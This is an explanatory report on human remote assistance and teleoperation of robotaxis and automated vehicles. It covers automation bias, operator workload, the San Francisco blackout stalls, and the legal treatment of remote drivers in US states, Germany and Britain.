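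Besides training, there is another likely explanation for the difference between the cadets and the civilians. In the practice rounds, the cadets identified 77% of the aircraft correctly and the civilians 52%, barely better than chance, so the civilians had good reason to take advice. The two surveys were also three years apart, and the public had a great deal of exposure to AI in that time. Kahn and colleagues say they cannot prove that training caused the difference.

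### When the bias is weaker, and when it is stronger

Experts doing their own jobs seem less prone to automation bias than volunteers doing unfamiliar tasks. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used paid online workers who had no stake in the answer, while all four that did not find the bias used experts on realistic tasks. But Patriot crews were professionals with lives at stake, so expertise and motivation are not enough to prevent the bias when operators cannot check the machine's findings.

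The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people corrected an AI's labels. They corrected fewer of its errors when a correction took extra work, and when they viewed AI favourably. People may also rely more on machines that are reliable. A review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied.

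The effect of time pressure is less clear. In *Effects of Time Pressure*, Cummings, Boussemart and colleagues asked people to plan missile strikes with an automated assistant. Participants used the assistant more often under time pressure, but their approach to the problem did not change significantly. *Stuck on Suggestions* describes the wider evidence as ambiguous.

Designers can reduce some over-reliance by having the machine give no advice when it is unsure. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with clinicians and found that it reduced the harm from bad advice overall but made them miss more of the cases they should have caught. Reducing errors of commission may therefore add errors of omission. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, concludes from its case studies that interfaces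 contribute to automation bias even among highly trained users such as pilots.

### A reviewer who adds errors

Suppose a machine makes 1,000 proposals and 20 are wrong. A human reviewer catches half of the wrong ones, leaving 10, but also overturns 2% of the 980 correct proposals, which adds about 20 new errors. The review has increased the number of errors from 20 to about 30.

The errors left after review are the wrong proposals the reviewer misses plus the correct ones the reviewer overturns. The table shows how the total changes with the machine and the reviewer, assuming the reviewer corrects every error they catch.

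| Wrong proposals in 1,000 | Share of errors caught | Share of correct proposals overturned | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50% | 2% | about 30 |
| 20 | 90% | 2% | about 22 |
| 20 | 50% | 0.5% | about 15 |
| 100 | 50% | 2% | about 68 |

Even a reviewer who catches 90% of the errors does slight harm in the second row. When the machine is this accurate, leaving correct proposals alone matters more than catching a few more errors. The same mediocre reviewer helps considerably when the machine is wrong 100 times in 1,000. So a reviewer who was useful when a system was new may become harmful as the system improves, unless the reviewer improves too.

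The count treats all errors as equally serious, but they seldom are. If accepting a wrong proposal would send a car into a cyclist, and overturning a correct one would only keep the car waiting at the kerb, preventing 10 collisions may justify 20 needless waits. Wrongly overruling the system is far more dangerous for a Patriot crew, because the missile may kill them if they reject a genuine warning. Results like these are one reason some legal scholars doubt laws that rely on human oversight.

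### From one machine to many

A remote driver steers one vehicle. Companies would like each remote worker to handle many, because employing one driver per car saves little in wages. An operator responsible for twenty cars can't steer them all at once, so the operator has to watch them or wait for requests.

Suppose an operator watches 20 cars by looking at each one's video for three seconds in turn. Each car goes unwatched for 57 seconds of every minute, and at 50 km/h it travels about 800 metres in that time. One operator can watch this many cars only if the cars raise an alarm when something is wrong, and the operator will miss any problem they don't flag.

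Now suppose the operator only answers requests, and each of the 20 cars needs one minute of help an hour, at random times. The operator is busy for a third of the hour, so about one request in three has to wait. With 40 cars, about two in three do. If a network failure or a flooded road stops all 20 cars at once, the last one waits 19 minutes. The number of cars per operator is therefore of little use for judging safety unless one also knows how often the cars need help, for how long, and whether they tend to need it at the same time.

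*Introducing ROADS* (2025), a study of remote operators guiding automated vehicles past road works, had operators handle requests that arrived in parallel. It repeats a question Hashimoto and colleagues raised about a fleet of small carts. If one cart needs the operator's full attention, how many extra people must take over the others? An operator who switches vehicles also needs time to understand the new scene, and a simple ratio of operators to vehicles leaves out that time.

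Better displays may help, but there is still little evidence. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026) had 18 people monitor a simulated self-driving car or drone while up to three other vehicles converged on it. Some trials used screens, some used a vest that vibrated on the side the danger came from, and some used both. Participants rated their own situational awareness higher with the vest, with no increase in workload. They found the drone harder to monitor than the car because danger could also come from above or below.

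Participants rated their awareness higher with the vest alone than with the screens alone. They may have felt well informed without knowing much about the scene, and Wang and colleagues cite research linking this rating scale to confidence. Participants monitored only one vehicle at a time, and the danger appeared after about ten seconds, so the experiment could not test whether the vest would help someone monitoring twenty vehicles near the end of a quiet shift.

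### Which findings apply to a remote driver

Loss of vigilance and errors of omission are mainly problems for people supervising automation, because a remote driver's lapses show at once. But a remote driver becomes more like a supervisor if the car brakes for obstacles by itself and the driver comes to rely on that braking.

Remote drivers can also make errors of commission when their display recommends a speed or a path, though not when it shows only plain video, which gives them no recommendation to follow blindly. A remote driver with a poor video link is also much like the crew of the isolated battery that shot down the Tornado, because both must make quick decisions from an incomplete picture.

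According to Hawley, the officer in the F/A-18 shootdown misunderstood what the system would do once the launchers were ready. Similar confusion could happen whenever control passes between a person and a machine. For example, a remote operator could release the brake to prepare for a manoeuvre, unaware that the car's software would drive off once the brake was released.

Loss of skill may be worst for workers who steer only in emergencies. The Las Vegas trainees improved sharply over 400 kilometres, and a worker who only moves stuck cars 50 metres at a time would need 8,000 rescues to cover that distance. Such workers would need regular practice on a test track or in a simulator, even if they rarely had to rescue a car.

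The typical danger with remote assistants is closer to that of a reviewer who overturns correct proposals. For example, a car may correctly stop for a person lying in the road, and the assistant may mistake the person for a bag and overrule it.

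## Robotaxis in the United States

In the United States, whether a remote assistant who wrongly overrules a car has any of a driver's legal duties depends on the state. Legislators have mostly written rules for remote human drivers and for cars that drive themselves, and a remote assistant is neither.

### Who counts as the operator

Alabama law distinguishes teleoperation from autonomy. *Automated Commercial Motor Vehicles and Teleoperation* (2025), a chapter of the Code of Alabama, covers trucks and other commercial vehicles that run with nobody in the cab. The vehicle's owner counts as its operator when software drives, but a person driving remotely counts as the operator during that time. The Code of Alabama (2021) defines a remote driver as someone outside the vehicle who can perform the entire driving task, so an assistant who can only suggest a route does not qualify.

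When a truck switches from software to remote control mid-trip, its operator changes. The owner is responsible if the truck runs a red light just before the switch, and the remote driver is responsible if it runs one just after.

*Alabama (2019) SB 47 (Autonomous Commercial Vehicles)* (2019) declares the automated system licensed, since software can't take a driving test. A remote driver needs an ordinary driving licence, according to the compliance publisher J. J. Keller (2025).

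The law's choice of operator also affects whom an injured person can sue. The journalist Junko Yoshida, in *Robotaxi's Million Dollar Question*, interviewed Susanna Gallun, a lawyer who studies transport policy at the University of Texas at Austin. Gallun says that in Alabama a victim can sue the remote driver for negligence, as with any other motorist, and the employer may be liable too. She says Texas makes the automated driving system the operator. The victim then has no driver to sue and needs a claim against the product or the company behind it. Koopman told Yoshida that such claims are too expensive for individual victims and unlikely to succeed, because they require reverse engineering the software.

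The Texas statute of 2017 differs slightly from Gallun's summary. While a driving system is engaged, the statute treats its owner as the operator, for the purposes of traffic law only, and the system itself as licensed. If the Tesla's software was no longer engaged when the car hit the stump in the Houston crash, the ordinary law of negligent driving arguably applies to the person in the control room.

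*Track 1A Decision*, a proposed ruling by Commissioner Matthew Baker (2026) of the California Public Utilities Commission, quotes the state's definition of an autonomous vehicle as one with technology capable of driving "without the active physical control or monitoring of a natural person". A car that could move only under remote control would not meet this definition, but a robotaxi still meets it while a remote worker is steering. California regulates the workers separately, through the DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.8 Regulations*, which sets requirements that manufacturers must meet for the qualifications and training of both remote drivers and remote assistants. Alabama's rules do not cover remote assistants.

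Since July 2026, California police who see a driverless car break a traffic rule can issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance", as the law firm Covington explains in *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). The officer doesn't have to work out who or what was in control, and the manufacturer has 72 hours to respond.

Florida comes closest to treating teleoperation and autonomy as a single category. Its 2019 law makes the automated driving system the operator while it is engaged. The law also allows a car to run under remote control with nobody inside, and treats such a car as fully autonomous for several purposes, including duties after a crash. The remote operator must still be in the United States and hold an American driving licence.

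| State and mode | Who answers for a traffic violation | Who needs a licence | Who pays for a crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alabama, software driving | The vehicle's owner | Nobody; the system counts as licensed | Insurance of at least $2 million, according to J. J. Keller |
| Alabama, person driving remotely | The remote driver | The remote driver | The remote driver if negligent, and possibly the employer |
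| Texas, software driving | The owner of the driving system | Nobody; the system counts as licensed | The companies responsible, mainly through product-liability claims |
| California, robotaxi | The manufacturer receives the notice | Remote staff must meet state requirements | Whoever is liable; the manufacturer must show that it can cover $5 million |
| Florida, robotaxi | The driving system, while engaged | Any remote operator | Insurance of at least $1 million |

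None of these rules settles what happens when an assistant's bad advice causes a crash. Gallun calls remote assistance a grey zone.

### What the remote workers can do

Markey's report on remote staff is based on letters that give the most detailed public account of these jobs. The first letter is from the trucking company Aurora (2026).

When a Waymo car's software encounters an ambiguous situation, it sends a request to a human agent. The software remains in control and usually resolves the question before anyone replies. If it does not, an agent certified for that type of request looks at the scene and answers. The agent may simply say whether a passenger has left the car, or may suggest a path around an obstacle. The software compares a suggested path with what its sensors detect, then follows it, delays or refuses. In one case Waymo describes, a car held back from a suggested path because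 a cyclist was about to enter it. After answering, the agent returns to a common pool and takes the next request from any car. The exchange takes "a matter of seconds" on average.

Waymo's agents cannot check on a car on their own initiative and start driving it. A more senior group in the United States, the Event Response Team, handles crashes, police and towing. Only its members may use the tool that prompts a stopped car to move at 2 mph, which Waymo built to get cars out of a lane on a high-speed road and onto the shoulder.

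Tesla's workers can do much more. They may change a car's path, move it a short distance forwards or backwards, reboot its systems or, if everything else fails, drive it. Tesla told Markey that a worker can take over only at 2 mph or less and can then drive at up to 10 mph, after the software has checked the connection and the state of the car. Tesla gave no figure for latency. At 10 mph, each 0.3 seconds of delay adds about 1.3 metres to the stopping distance, enough to matter next to a wall or a pedestrian.

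Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, calls its remote workers "TeleGuidance tacticians". They can assess a scene or suggest a path but cannot drive. Zoox also tracks how busy they are and will take robotaxis out of service if there are too few tacticians to help them. This is a sensible precaution against the queues described earlier, provided the company acts before demand peaks.

| | Waymo | Tesla | Zoox |
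|---|---|---|---|
| Can a remote worker drive? | No, apart from the 2 mph prompt | Yes, up to 10 mph, as a last resort | No |
| Where they work | Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines | Austin and Palo Alto | United States |
| One-way latency | Typically 150 ms from American centres, 250 ms from abroad | Not disclosed | 333 ms at worst |
| Staffing | About 70 on duty for 3,000 cars | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
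| How often they help | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

Working conditions differ just as much. Aurora's assistants work 12-hour shifts, three or four days a week. May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, limits shifts to under eight hours and requires a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. Both companies say their assistants cannot drive. Aurora's longer shifts may be acceptable if that makes fatigue less dangerous, but neither company has published the error rates needed to judge this.

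### The workers in the Philippines

About half of Waymo's remote assistance workers are in the Philippines. Mauricio Peña, the company's safety chief, told a Senate committee in February 2026 that some of them were there, Axios reported. *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (The Star, 2026) reports that Senator Ed Markey and Buddy Carter, a Republican congressman, have both raised concerns about the workers.

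The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey objects to the workers' distance from the cars, their foreign licences and the possibility that foreign law will govern sensitive data. The objection to distance is weak, because signals from the Philippines take an extra tenth of a second each way, which makes little difference when a worker takes several seconds to answer.

The objection about licences is stronger. Waymo requires its Philippine staff to hold a local driving licence and says it trains them in American road rules. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator, found that a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended had relied on incorrect information from a remote assistant. The mistake concerned a legal duty to stop, the kind of rule a driving test covers. The case shows that an assistant's knowledge of road rules matters even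 when the assistant never steers. It does not show that overseas staff are worse, because Markey's office did not know whether the assistant held an American licence.

Data security is harder to judge from outside. Waymo says it encrypts the connection, bans personal devices from the operations floor and restricts agents to the tools they are certified to use. These precautions address the risk of a careless or dishonest worker but do less to protect against a foreign government that demands access.

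### What the companies would not disclose

All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their staff intervene. Most cited trade secrets or said the numbers would be misleading. Waymo argued that one can learn little about its cars from the raw number of requests because the software resolves most of them before a person answers.

That objection is fair for a count of requests, but it doesn't apply to another figure Markey asked for, the share of sessions that led to human input changing the car's driving plan. Motional instead reported that help with unusual stationary obstacles fell from about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 to about 6%. This suggests that the software improved at one task, but it doesn't show whether the total number of interactions rose or fell.

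Waymo also declined to give its ratio of workers to vehicles, although it disclosed both numbers, which appear together in its *Advice, not control* (2026). It did not say how many agents are available to one city at a busy hour, which had recently mattered in San Francisco.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights across the city went dark. Waymo's software treats a dark light as a four-way stop, but sometimes it also sent a request to a remote assistant to confirm that the car could proceed, and the car waited for a reply. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution during its early deployment, according to *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company's first public account.

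Waymo (2026), a later filing to the state's Public Utilities Commission, gives a timeline. Lights began to fail around noon, and for several hours the cars had no notable trouble. At about 5 p.m., confirmation requests rose well above normal and replies slowed. Waymo suspended its service at 5.55 p.m. By then, some cars were stopped at intersections. One resident told Fortune (2025) that five were at the traffic light outside his apartment.

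A single power cut can produce requests faster than agents can answer them, even if each answer takes only a moment. Suppose 600 cars request confirmation at the same time and each answer takes 20 seconds. Seventy agents doing nothing else would need nearly three minutes to clear the queue. By then, the first cars through have reached another traffic light that is out and may have sent another request.

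Waymo counted 829 of its cars in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and met the commission's definition of a car unable to proceed without outside help. More than 96% of these stops ended when the car drove on by itself. The SFCTA, San Francisco's county transportation authority, reports 63 cases in which people had to retrieve a car, which is consistent with that percentage. It also describes "over 1500 Waymo robotaxis" as stalled, but it seems to have counted stops as cars.

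Waymo's first account emphasised that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that day. The 1,593 long stops amount to about one for every four or five crossings. The rate at dark lights was lower, because the count includes stops for traffic and other causes, but Waymo has not said how much lower. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that Waymo at first claimed the number of stops was confidential. Waymo released the figure three weeks later.

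Waymo's filing gives the least detail about the emergency services. It mentions two cars that first responders moved by hand, but Waymo declines to speculate about the responders' wider experience. City officials at the SFCTA reported that at least three cars got in the way of emergency crews. The cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them the substation fire. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that emergency staff called Waymo's hotline 31 times and once waited 53 minutes. The hotline and the assistance queue therefore failed at the same time, when either might have made up for the other.

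Soon afterwards, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith suggested in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that the cars might have lost their connection, rejected the advice they received or been held up by a poor system for ordering requests. Waymo's explanation of a backlog at least partly fits the third possibility. Smith noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others, so answering requests in the order they arrived could leave a line of cars stuck behind one that was still waiting.

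### Taking the person out of the loop

Waymo has since set up alerts for sudden rises in requests, and it can mark an area as blacked out to give its cars more context. Chinmay Jain, a Waymo product manager, told San Francisco's supervisors that in a regionwide outage, cars at dark traffic lights "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" (ABC7 News, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, 2026).

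Waymo responded to a shortage of human confirmation largely by reducing its cars' need for it. If the assistants had almost always agreed with the software, this removes a delay with little loss of safety, but if they had often corrected it, Waymo has removed a check in the conditions where it was most useful. The company's records would show how often the assistants corrected the software.

Koopman told Insurance Journal that "if you get a response to a blackout wrong," regulators should demand evidence that a company can handle an earthquake (*Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, 2025). An earthquake could be harder than a power cut because it might bring down the mobile network too. The cars would then have to clear the road without remote help.

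### New rules in the states and none yet from Congress

Texas has tightened its rules after robotaxis blocked first responders. The new requirements include licensing, emergency response plans and stronger oversight of fleets, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026). An emergency plan matters both for autonomous cars waiting for remote advice and for teleoperated cars that have lost their remote driver, so requiring one is useful even if the law doesn't sharply distinguish autonomy from teleoperation.

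The California Legislature's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* takes a stricter approach to staffing. The bill would require remote workers to be in the United States, hold a California licence and number at least one for every three robotaxis. A fleet of 3,000 would need 1,000 people on duty, whereas Waymo has about 70. In the example of 600 waiting cars, that ratio would cut the queue from three minutes to one. On an ordinary day, though, most of those people would have very little to do, and boredom would make them worse at the job. A limit on how long a car may block a lane while it waits would target the harm more directly and let companies choose between more staff and better software.

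The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators, whose members run state licensing agencies, publishes voluntary guidance. Its *Guidelines for Regulating Vehicles with Automated Driving Systems* (2024) covers qualifications for remote drivers and remote assistants. It also calls for a visible signal on the vehicle when the automated system is driving. If the signal turned off whenever a person took over, it would help a police officer tell whether software or a remote driver was driving. It would not show whether the software was acting on an assistant's advice.

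When Markey's office published its findings in spring 2026, there were no federal standards for remote assistance, and he had not yet introduced his proposed bill. Federal regulators do have some influence through crash reporting, which they require of all the companies for certain crashes, but a report comes too late to prevent the crash. They also allow Zoox to operate under an exemption from vehicle safety standards that expressly permits remote guidance and sets training and reporting conditions, but those conditions do not apply to its competitors.

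### Is remote assistance a kind of driving?

Waymo's figures make it implausible that people are secretly driving its cars. With 70 agents on duty at all times, the company has 11,760 hours of agent work a week for 400,000 paid trips. That is an average of less than two minutes per trip, even if agents never take breaks, so most of each trip must happen without an agent watching.

The same figures are consistent with a lot of advice. If each answer takes ten seconds, two minutes would allow about ten answers per trip. The real number may be far smaller, but outsiders can't rule out ten because the companies are secretive.

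Waymo also points to an audit by TÜV SÜD, a German testing company, which checked whether Waymo's remote work met the industry's definition of assistance. The auditors spent several days at a Waymo facility, so the audit is better evidence than a company statement. But they used a standard from an industry consortium, and Aurora says it "led the charge" to create the definitions. The audit supports Waymo's claim that its agents don't drive, but it is much weaker evidence about how often their advice is wrong or what happens when it is.

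The companies assure the public that their cars will ignore dangerous advice. The school bus case is a counterexample, and there is reason to expect others. A car can reject a path that leads into a cyclist because its sensors detect the cyclist. But when the software can't tell whether a bus is loading children, it has little basis for rejecting a wrong answer from the assistant. The assurance is therefore weakest in the situations that companies employ assistants to handle.

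The power cut also raises doubt about how autonomous the cars are. According to Smith, a car that merely pauses in a live lane until someone helps, where a human driver would not, is arguably Level 3 rather than Level 4. Waymo designed its cars to pull over by themselves if the connection fails, but in San Francisco the connection worked, the answers came late, and some cars stayed where they were.

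The industry's claim is therefore mostly right about Waymo and Zoox, and wrong about Tesla whenever one of its workers takes direct control. Critics go too far if they treat every answer a remote worker gives as hidden driving. They have a stronger case when they object, as Koopman does, to the inference that people who don't drive have no part in safety. An assistant at Waymo can decide whether a car passes a school bus. In Alabama or Texas, the operator under the law would be the owner of the vehicle or its driving system rather than that assistant, and the victim would still have to find out that the assistant existed.

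## Separate rules for remote drivers in Germany and Britain

Germany has one law for vehicles that drive themselves and another for vehicles that a person drives remotely. The remote person has a different legal role under each. In Britain, the government's advisers have made much the same distinction but want as little as possible to depend on it.

### Germany's technical supervisor

In 2021 the German parliament added rules on autonomous vehicles to the Road Traffic Act, the *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (1909). They cover Level 4 vehicles in approved operating areas, as the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) explains. While the autonomous function is running, the vehicle legally has no driver. Its keeper, the person or company that operates it, must provide a technical supervisor instead.

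Suppose a self-driving minibus can pass a broken-down lorry only by crossing a solid white line. The minibus stops and sends the supervisor a proposed path and the data needed to judge it. If the supervisor approves, the minibus carries out the manoeuvre itself. It must not carry out any instruction that would endanger someone. The supervisor can also switch off the autonomous function at any time, and the minibus then brings itself to a safe stop. Between requests, the supervisor doesn't have to watch the road. The job is similar to a Waymo agent's, except that German law names the role and lists its duties.

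The 2021 law did not cover companies that wanted a person to drive remotely, so they needed individual exemptions. A national ordinance, published in the Bundesgesetzblatt as *Verordnung über Ausnahmen von straßenverkehrsrechtlichen Vorschriften für ferngelenkte Kraftfahrzeuge* (2025), took effect on 1 December 2025 and expires on 30 November 2030. It does not change the rules on autonomous vehicles.

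### What the German ordinance requires

Under German law, a remote driver is the vehicle's driver while they control it or are obliged to control it, even if they look away from the screen.

In Germany, a remote operator must be at least 21, have held a European licence for that class of vehicle for three years without a break, and meet the legal fitness standard for drivers who carry passengers. Anyone with more than three penalty points is automatically unsuitable. The vehicle's keeper must employ operators directly and train them, including in how to compensate for latency. Operators take a breath test for alcohol before work, and while they work a device continuously checks that they are in their seat and paying attention. If an operator leaves the seat or ignores a warning, the vehicle must stop by itself. Operators may drive only one vehicle at a time, and both they and their equipment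 must be in Germany.

A vehicle may be driven remotely only on roads the state authority has approved for it, and at no more than 80 km/h. In the application, the keeper has to map each stretch of road, including its schools, level crossings and mobile coverage. The authority must check places where the signal may be weak, such as tunnels and narrow streets between tall buildings.

The rule on delay is unusually precise. The ordinance adds the glass-to-glass latency of the video to the time that a command takes to reach the vehicle's steering or brakes. If the total exceeds 0.2 seconds, the operator gets a warning and must slow down to

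current speed × 0.2 ÷ total delay in seconds.

A van travelling at 50 km/h when the delay rises to 0.25 seconds has to slow to 40 km/h. At that speed, it travels as far in 0.25 seconds as it would in 0.2 seconds at 50 km/h. If the delay persists, the system repeats the calculation from the new speed. Read literally, the rule lowers the limit to 32 km/h, then to 26, and so on until the connection improves.

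This rule is cautious for braking, since a much smaller cut in speed would restore the original stopping distance. But it has a gap for steering, because the measurement ends when the command reaches the steering mechanism, and the wheels may take considerably longer to turn, as they did on the Kia in Luxembourg.

German law requires some automation in every teleoperated vehicle but does not treat the vehicle as autonomous. If its link to the remote driver fails, the vehicle must detect this and stop in the safest place possible, with its hazard lights on. The software for this does not have to meet the Road Traffic Act's standard for highly automated driving. The vehicle also needs a separate emergency braking system and, on motorways, lane-keeping assistance.

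Liability follows the ordinary rules of the Road Traffic Act. The keeper must compensate a victim even if no one was at fault. The driver is also liable unless they can show they were not at fault. The ordinance requires the keeper's insurance to cover the remote driver. The keeper must also record the delay throughout every remote drive and, after an incident, send the Federal Motor Transport Authority the data from ten seconds before to ten seconds after. American regulators have no comparable record of how Tesla's remote drivers perform.

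In *Germany*, its commentary on the ordinance, the law firm Bird & Bird criticises the treatment of remote drivers. It points out that a driver must set up a warning triangle after a breakdown, secure the load and wait at the scene of an accident. Someone in a control centre can do none of this. The ordinance partly addresses the problem by requiring applicants to explain how they will comply with traffic rules that assume a driver in the vehicle. A company could station a recovery crew nearby, for example. But the duty still falls on the remote driver, who may have no say in whether the crew turns up.

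Bird & Bird also objects to the rule that the keeper must employ the operator. The rule prevents a private car owner from hiring an outside company to drive the car home remotely after a party. It makes clear who is responsible for training, but a licence for the outside company could do the same. The Law Commission proposed such a licence for Britain.

### Who counts as a remote driver in Britain

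*Remote Driving* (2023) is advice to the British government from the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales. It followed a June 2022 issues paper that drew 41 written responses from developers, insurers, safety groups and others.

The Commission found that British law did not require a driver to be inside the vehicle and did not wholly prevent remote driving. But some old regulations suited the technology badly, such as one that requires a driver to have "proper control" of the vehicle and another that forbids leaving a vehicle unattended with its engine running. Lawyers couldn't tell developers how a court would apply these rules to someone in a control room, and this uncertainty discouraged careful companies while still allowing reckless ones to operate.

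The Law Commission defines a driver as someone who does any of the following:

- steers
- brakes, releases a brake or accelerates
- monitors the vehicle or its surroundings with a view to immediate and safety-critical intervention in the way it drives

Doing one of these things is enough to make someone a driver. The Commission cites a drunk man who sat in a car with its steering locked and released the handbrake, so that the car rolled 30 feet. A court convicted him of driving. If doing only part of the driving did not make someone a driver, nobody might be responsible for a vehicle that could not do the rest by itself.

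After the consultation, the Commission widened the part of its definition about monitoring so that every vehicle either drives itself or has a driver. In 2022 it had proposed to count a monitor as a driver only if they were ready to use the controls. Oxbotica, a self-driving software company, described a worker who flags obstacles that the software has missed but has no brake or steering wheel. Under that proposal, the software would not have counted as self-driving, because it needs the worker, and the worker would not have counted as a driver. The law would then have banned a system that might be safe.

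Under the proposals, a driver is "remote", at any distance, if they are outside the vehicle and need some aid other than spectacles to see what matters for safety. The Commission considered a proposed trial in which a safety driver would follow an automated vehicle in a second car. The safety driver would see the automated vehicle's back and sides clearly but would need a screen to see the road in front of it. They would be a remote driver beyond line of sight, because a camera failure would leave them unable to see a hazard. An owner who stands next to a car and parks it with a key fob would not be one.

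The Law Commission does not count remote assistants as drivers, but several respondents doubted that the two could be reliably distinguished. The transport research organisation TRL noted that if a vehicle's only safe manoeuvre is an emergency stop, "advising" it to perform one looks much like braking. Oxbotica pointed out that even drivers sitting in modern cars send their commands through electronics that may modify them. The Commission accepted that the boundary was "a matter of fact and degree" for the courts. Shi and colleagues' test, which depends on the stage at which the software uses the person's input, would be more definite, but a court would need expert evidence about the software to apply it.

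### Doubts about safety

Many respondents were unsure that remote driving could be safe without a self-driving system as backup. The law firm DAC Beachcroft called it "fundamentally unsafe for roads and other public places". The RAC Foundation, a motoring research charity, thought that safe remote driving was probably not impossible but that the conditions for it were implausible for now. Developers replied that well-trained, closely monitored professional drivers could more than make up for the added risks.

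The sharpest disagreement was about what a vehicle should do when it loses its link to the remote driver. Trilvee, a company that planned to deliver hire cars remotely, proposed that the car should switch on its hazard lights, brake firmly and hold its course. In Britain, a car that holds its course where the road bends left could end up facing oncoming traffic. The British Motorcyclists Federation argued that a vehicle able to cope with a lost link on every kind of road would have to be very nearly autonomous. TRL suggested a compromise in which vehicles driven slowly in towns would make an emergency stop, while those on motorways would have software that could steer them off the carriageway. This seems the most sensible answer, although a slow vehicle that stops blindly may still endanger a cyclist behind it.

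Other concerns had little to do with the connection. The Motor Insurers' Bureau, which compensates victims of uninsured drivers, observed that a remote driver can't smell an engine fire. Sustrans, a walking and cycling charity, worried that drivers in no danger themselves might take out a grudge or a bad mood on other people. After a crash, a remote driver can't give first aid and may struggle to talk to someone who is dazed and standing away from the microphone. Respondents also raised the risks of hacking, terrorism and a fire in the control centre, which could force every driver there to abandon their vehicles at once.

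The Law Commission found no clear answer to whether remote driving was safe enough, so it rejected universal standards for networks and workstations. Each organisation would have to show that its own operation was safe, which would be easier for a slow pod in a limited area than for a lorry on a motorway. Germany has written specific figures into law. A fixed figure such as 0.2 seconds is easier to enforce and applies equally to competitors, but it will be wrong for some vehicles, and there is still little evidence for any particular number.

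### A ban first, and licences later

As a short-term measure, the Commission proposed prohibiting remote driving beyond line of sight unless a safety driver is in the vehicle or the organisation has a Vehicle Special Order. British officials already use these individual exemptions for unusual vehicles and have used them for electric scooter trials. Applicants would have to show how the operation would be safe. Orders could cover paid deliveries of goods or of the vehicle itself, but the Commission thought ministers were unlikely to allow paid passenger services soon.

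Ministers could bring in this ban without a new Act of Parliament, but the penalty would be weak. The fine could not exceed £1,000 for most vehicles, or £2,500 for goods vehicles and those that carry more than eight passengers. The Commission therefore wanted a licensing system in the longer term, with large fines, inspections of control centres and the power to suspend a licence. An organisation that hid or misrepresented safety information in its application would commit a crime.

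Under this system, a company whose vehicles can drive themselves with nobody in charge on board would need one operator's licence for everything it does, including any remote driving. A company that uses only remote drivers would need a separate licence as an "entity for remote driving operation". The regulator would have the same powers over the first company whether a worker was assisting a vehicle or driving it at a given moment.

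Some developers told the Law Commission that they might put their drivers in Estonia or Belarus, where costs are lower. The Commission advised against allowing this until Britain has suitable international agreements. If a car in Leeds is weaving across the road and its driver is in Minsk, British police can't breathalyse the driver before they sober up, and may never manage to extradite them. British inspectors couldn't visit the control centre either. The Commission wanted to make driving from abroad a crime and to let police seize the vehicle, which would be in Britain. This argument is stronger than the objection to distance in the American debate over Waymo's Philippine staff, because it concerns enforcement rather than delay.

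### Victims and prosecutions

Someone injured by a remotely driven car may have trouble finding out whom to sue. The driver may have made a mistake, or the mobile network, the fallback software or the workstation may have failed. Each company could blame the others, and a victim who sued the wrong one might have to pay its legal costs. In some cases nobody would be legally at fault.

Under Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer pays the victim and then recovers the money from whoever was responsible. The Law Commission recommended extending this to remote driving, so that a single policy would cover self-driving, remote driving and any failed handover between them. Injured people could claim without limit, and third parties could claim up to £1.2 million for damaged property. One respondent had worried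 that control, and liability with it, might pass back and forth between driver and software as the connection wavered. Under a single policy, the victim would claim from the same insurer whichever was in control.

The distinction would still matter in criminal law. A remote driver who kills someone could be charged with causing death by dangerous driving. An assistant who tells a car to drive over a bag that turns out to contain concrete could be charged with gross negligence manslaughter, which requires far worse conduct, or prosecuted under health and safety law, which rarely happens to employees. This gap is hard to justify when the two workers may have made the same mistake.

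Under the Commission's proposal, a remote driver working for a licensed organisation would have a defence if a competent and careful remote driver in the same circumstances, including a poor signal or a badly designed workstation, would not have known about the problem or would not have avoided the offence. The defence would cover a driver who could not know that a tyre was bald, but not one who ignored an on-screen warning about it. Where the driver had a defence, the regulator could pursue the organisation. Germany's ordinance has no equivalent defence, so the driver is still left with the problem of the warning triangle.

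### The 2024 test and the person watching a screen

The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* is Britain's main law on self-driving vehicles. Under the Act, a vehicle travels "autonomously" if its own equipment, not an individual, is controlling it and no individual is monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention in the driving of the vehicle".

The second condition deals with supervisory control. Someone who never touches the controls can still prevent a vehicle from counting as autonomous.

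| What the remote worker is doing | Is the van travelling autonomously? |
|---|---|
| Steering or braking it | No, because a person controls it |
| Watching its cameras, ready to stop it if it misses a pedestrian | No, because a person is monitoring it in order to intervene at once |
| Waiting for a request, then confirming that an object is an empty bag | Yes, if the software still decides how to move |
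| Watching the cargo, or planning the next delivery | Yes |

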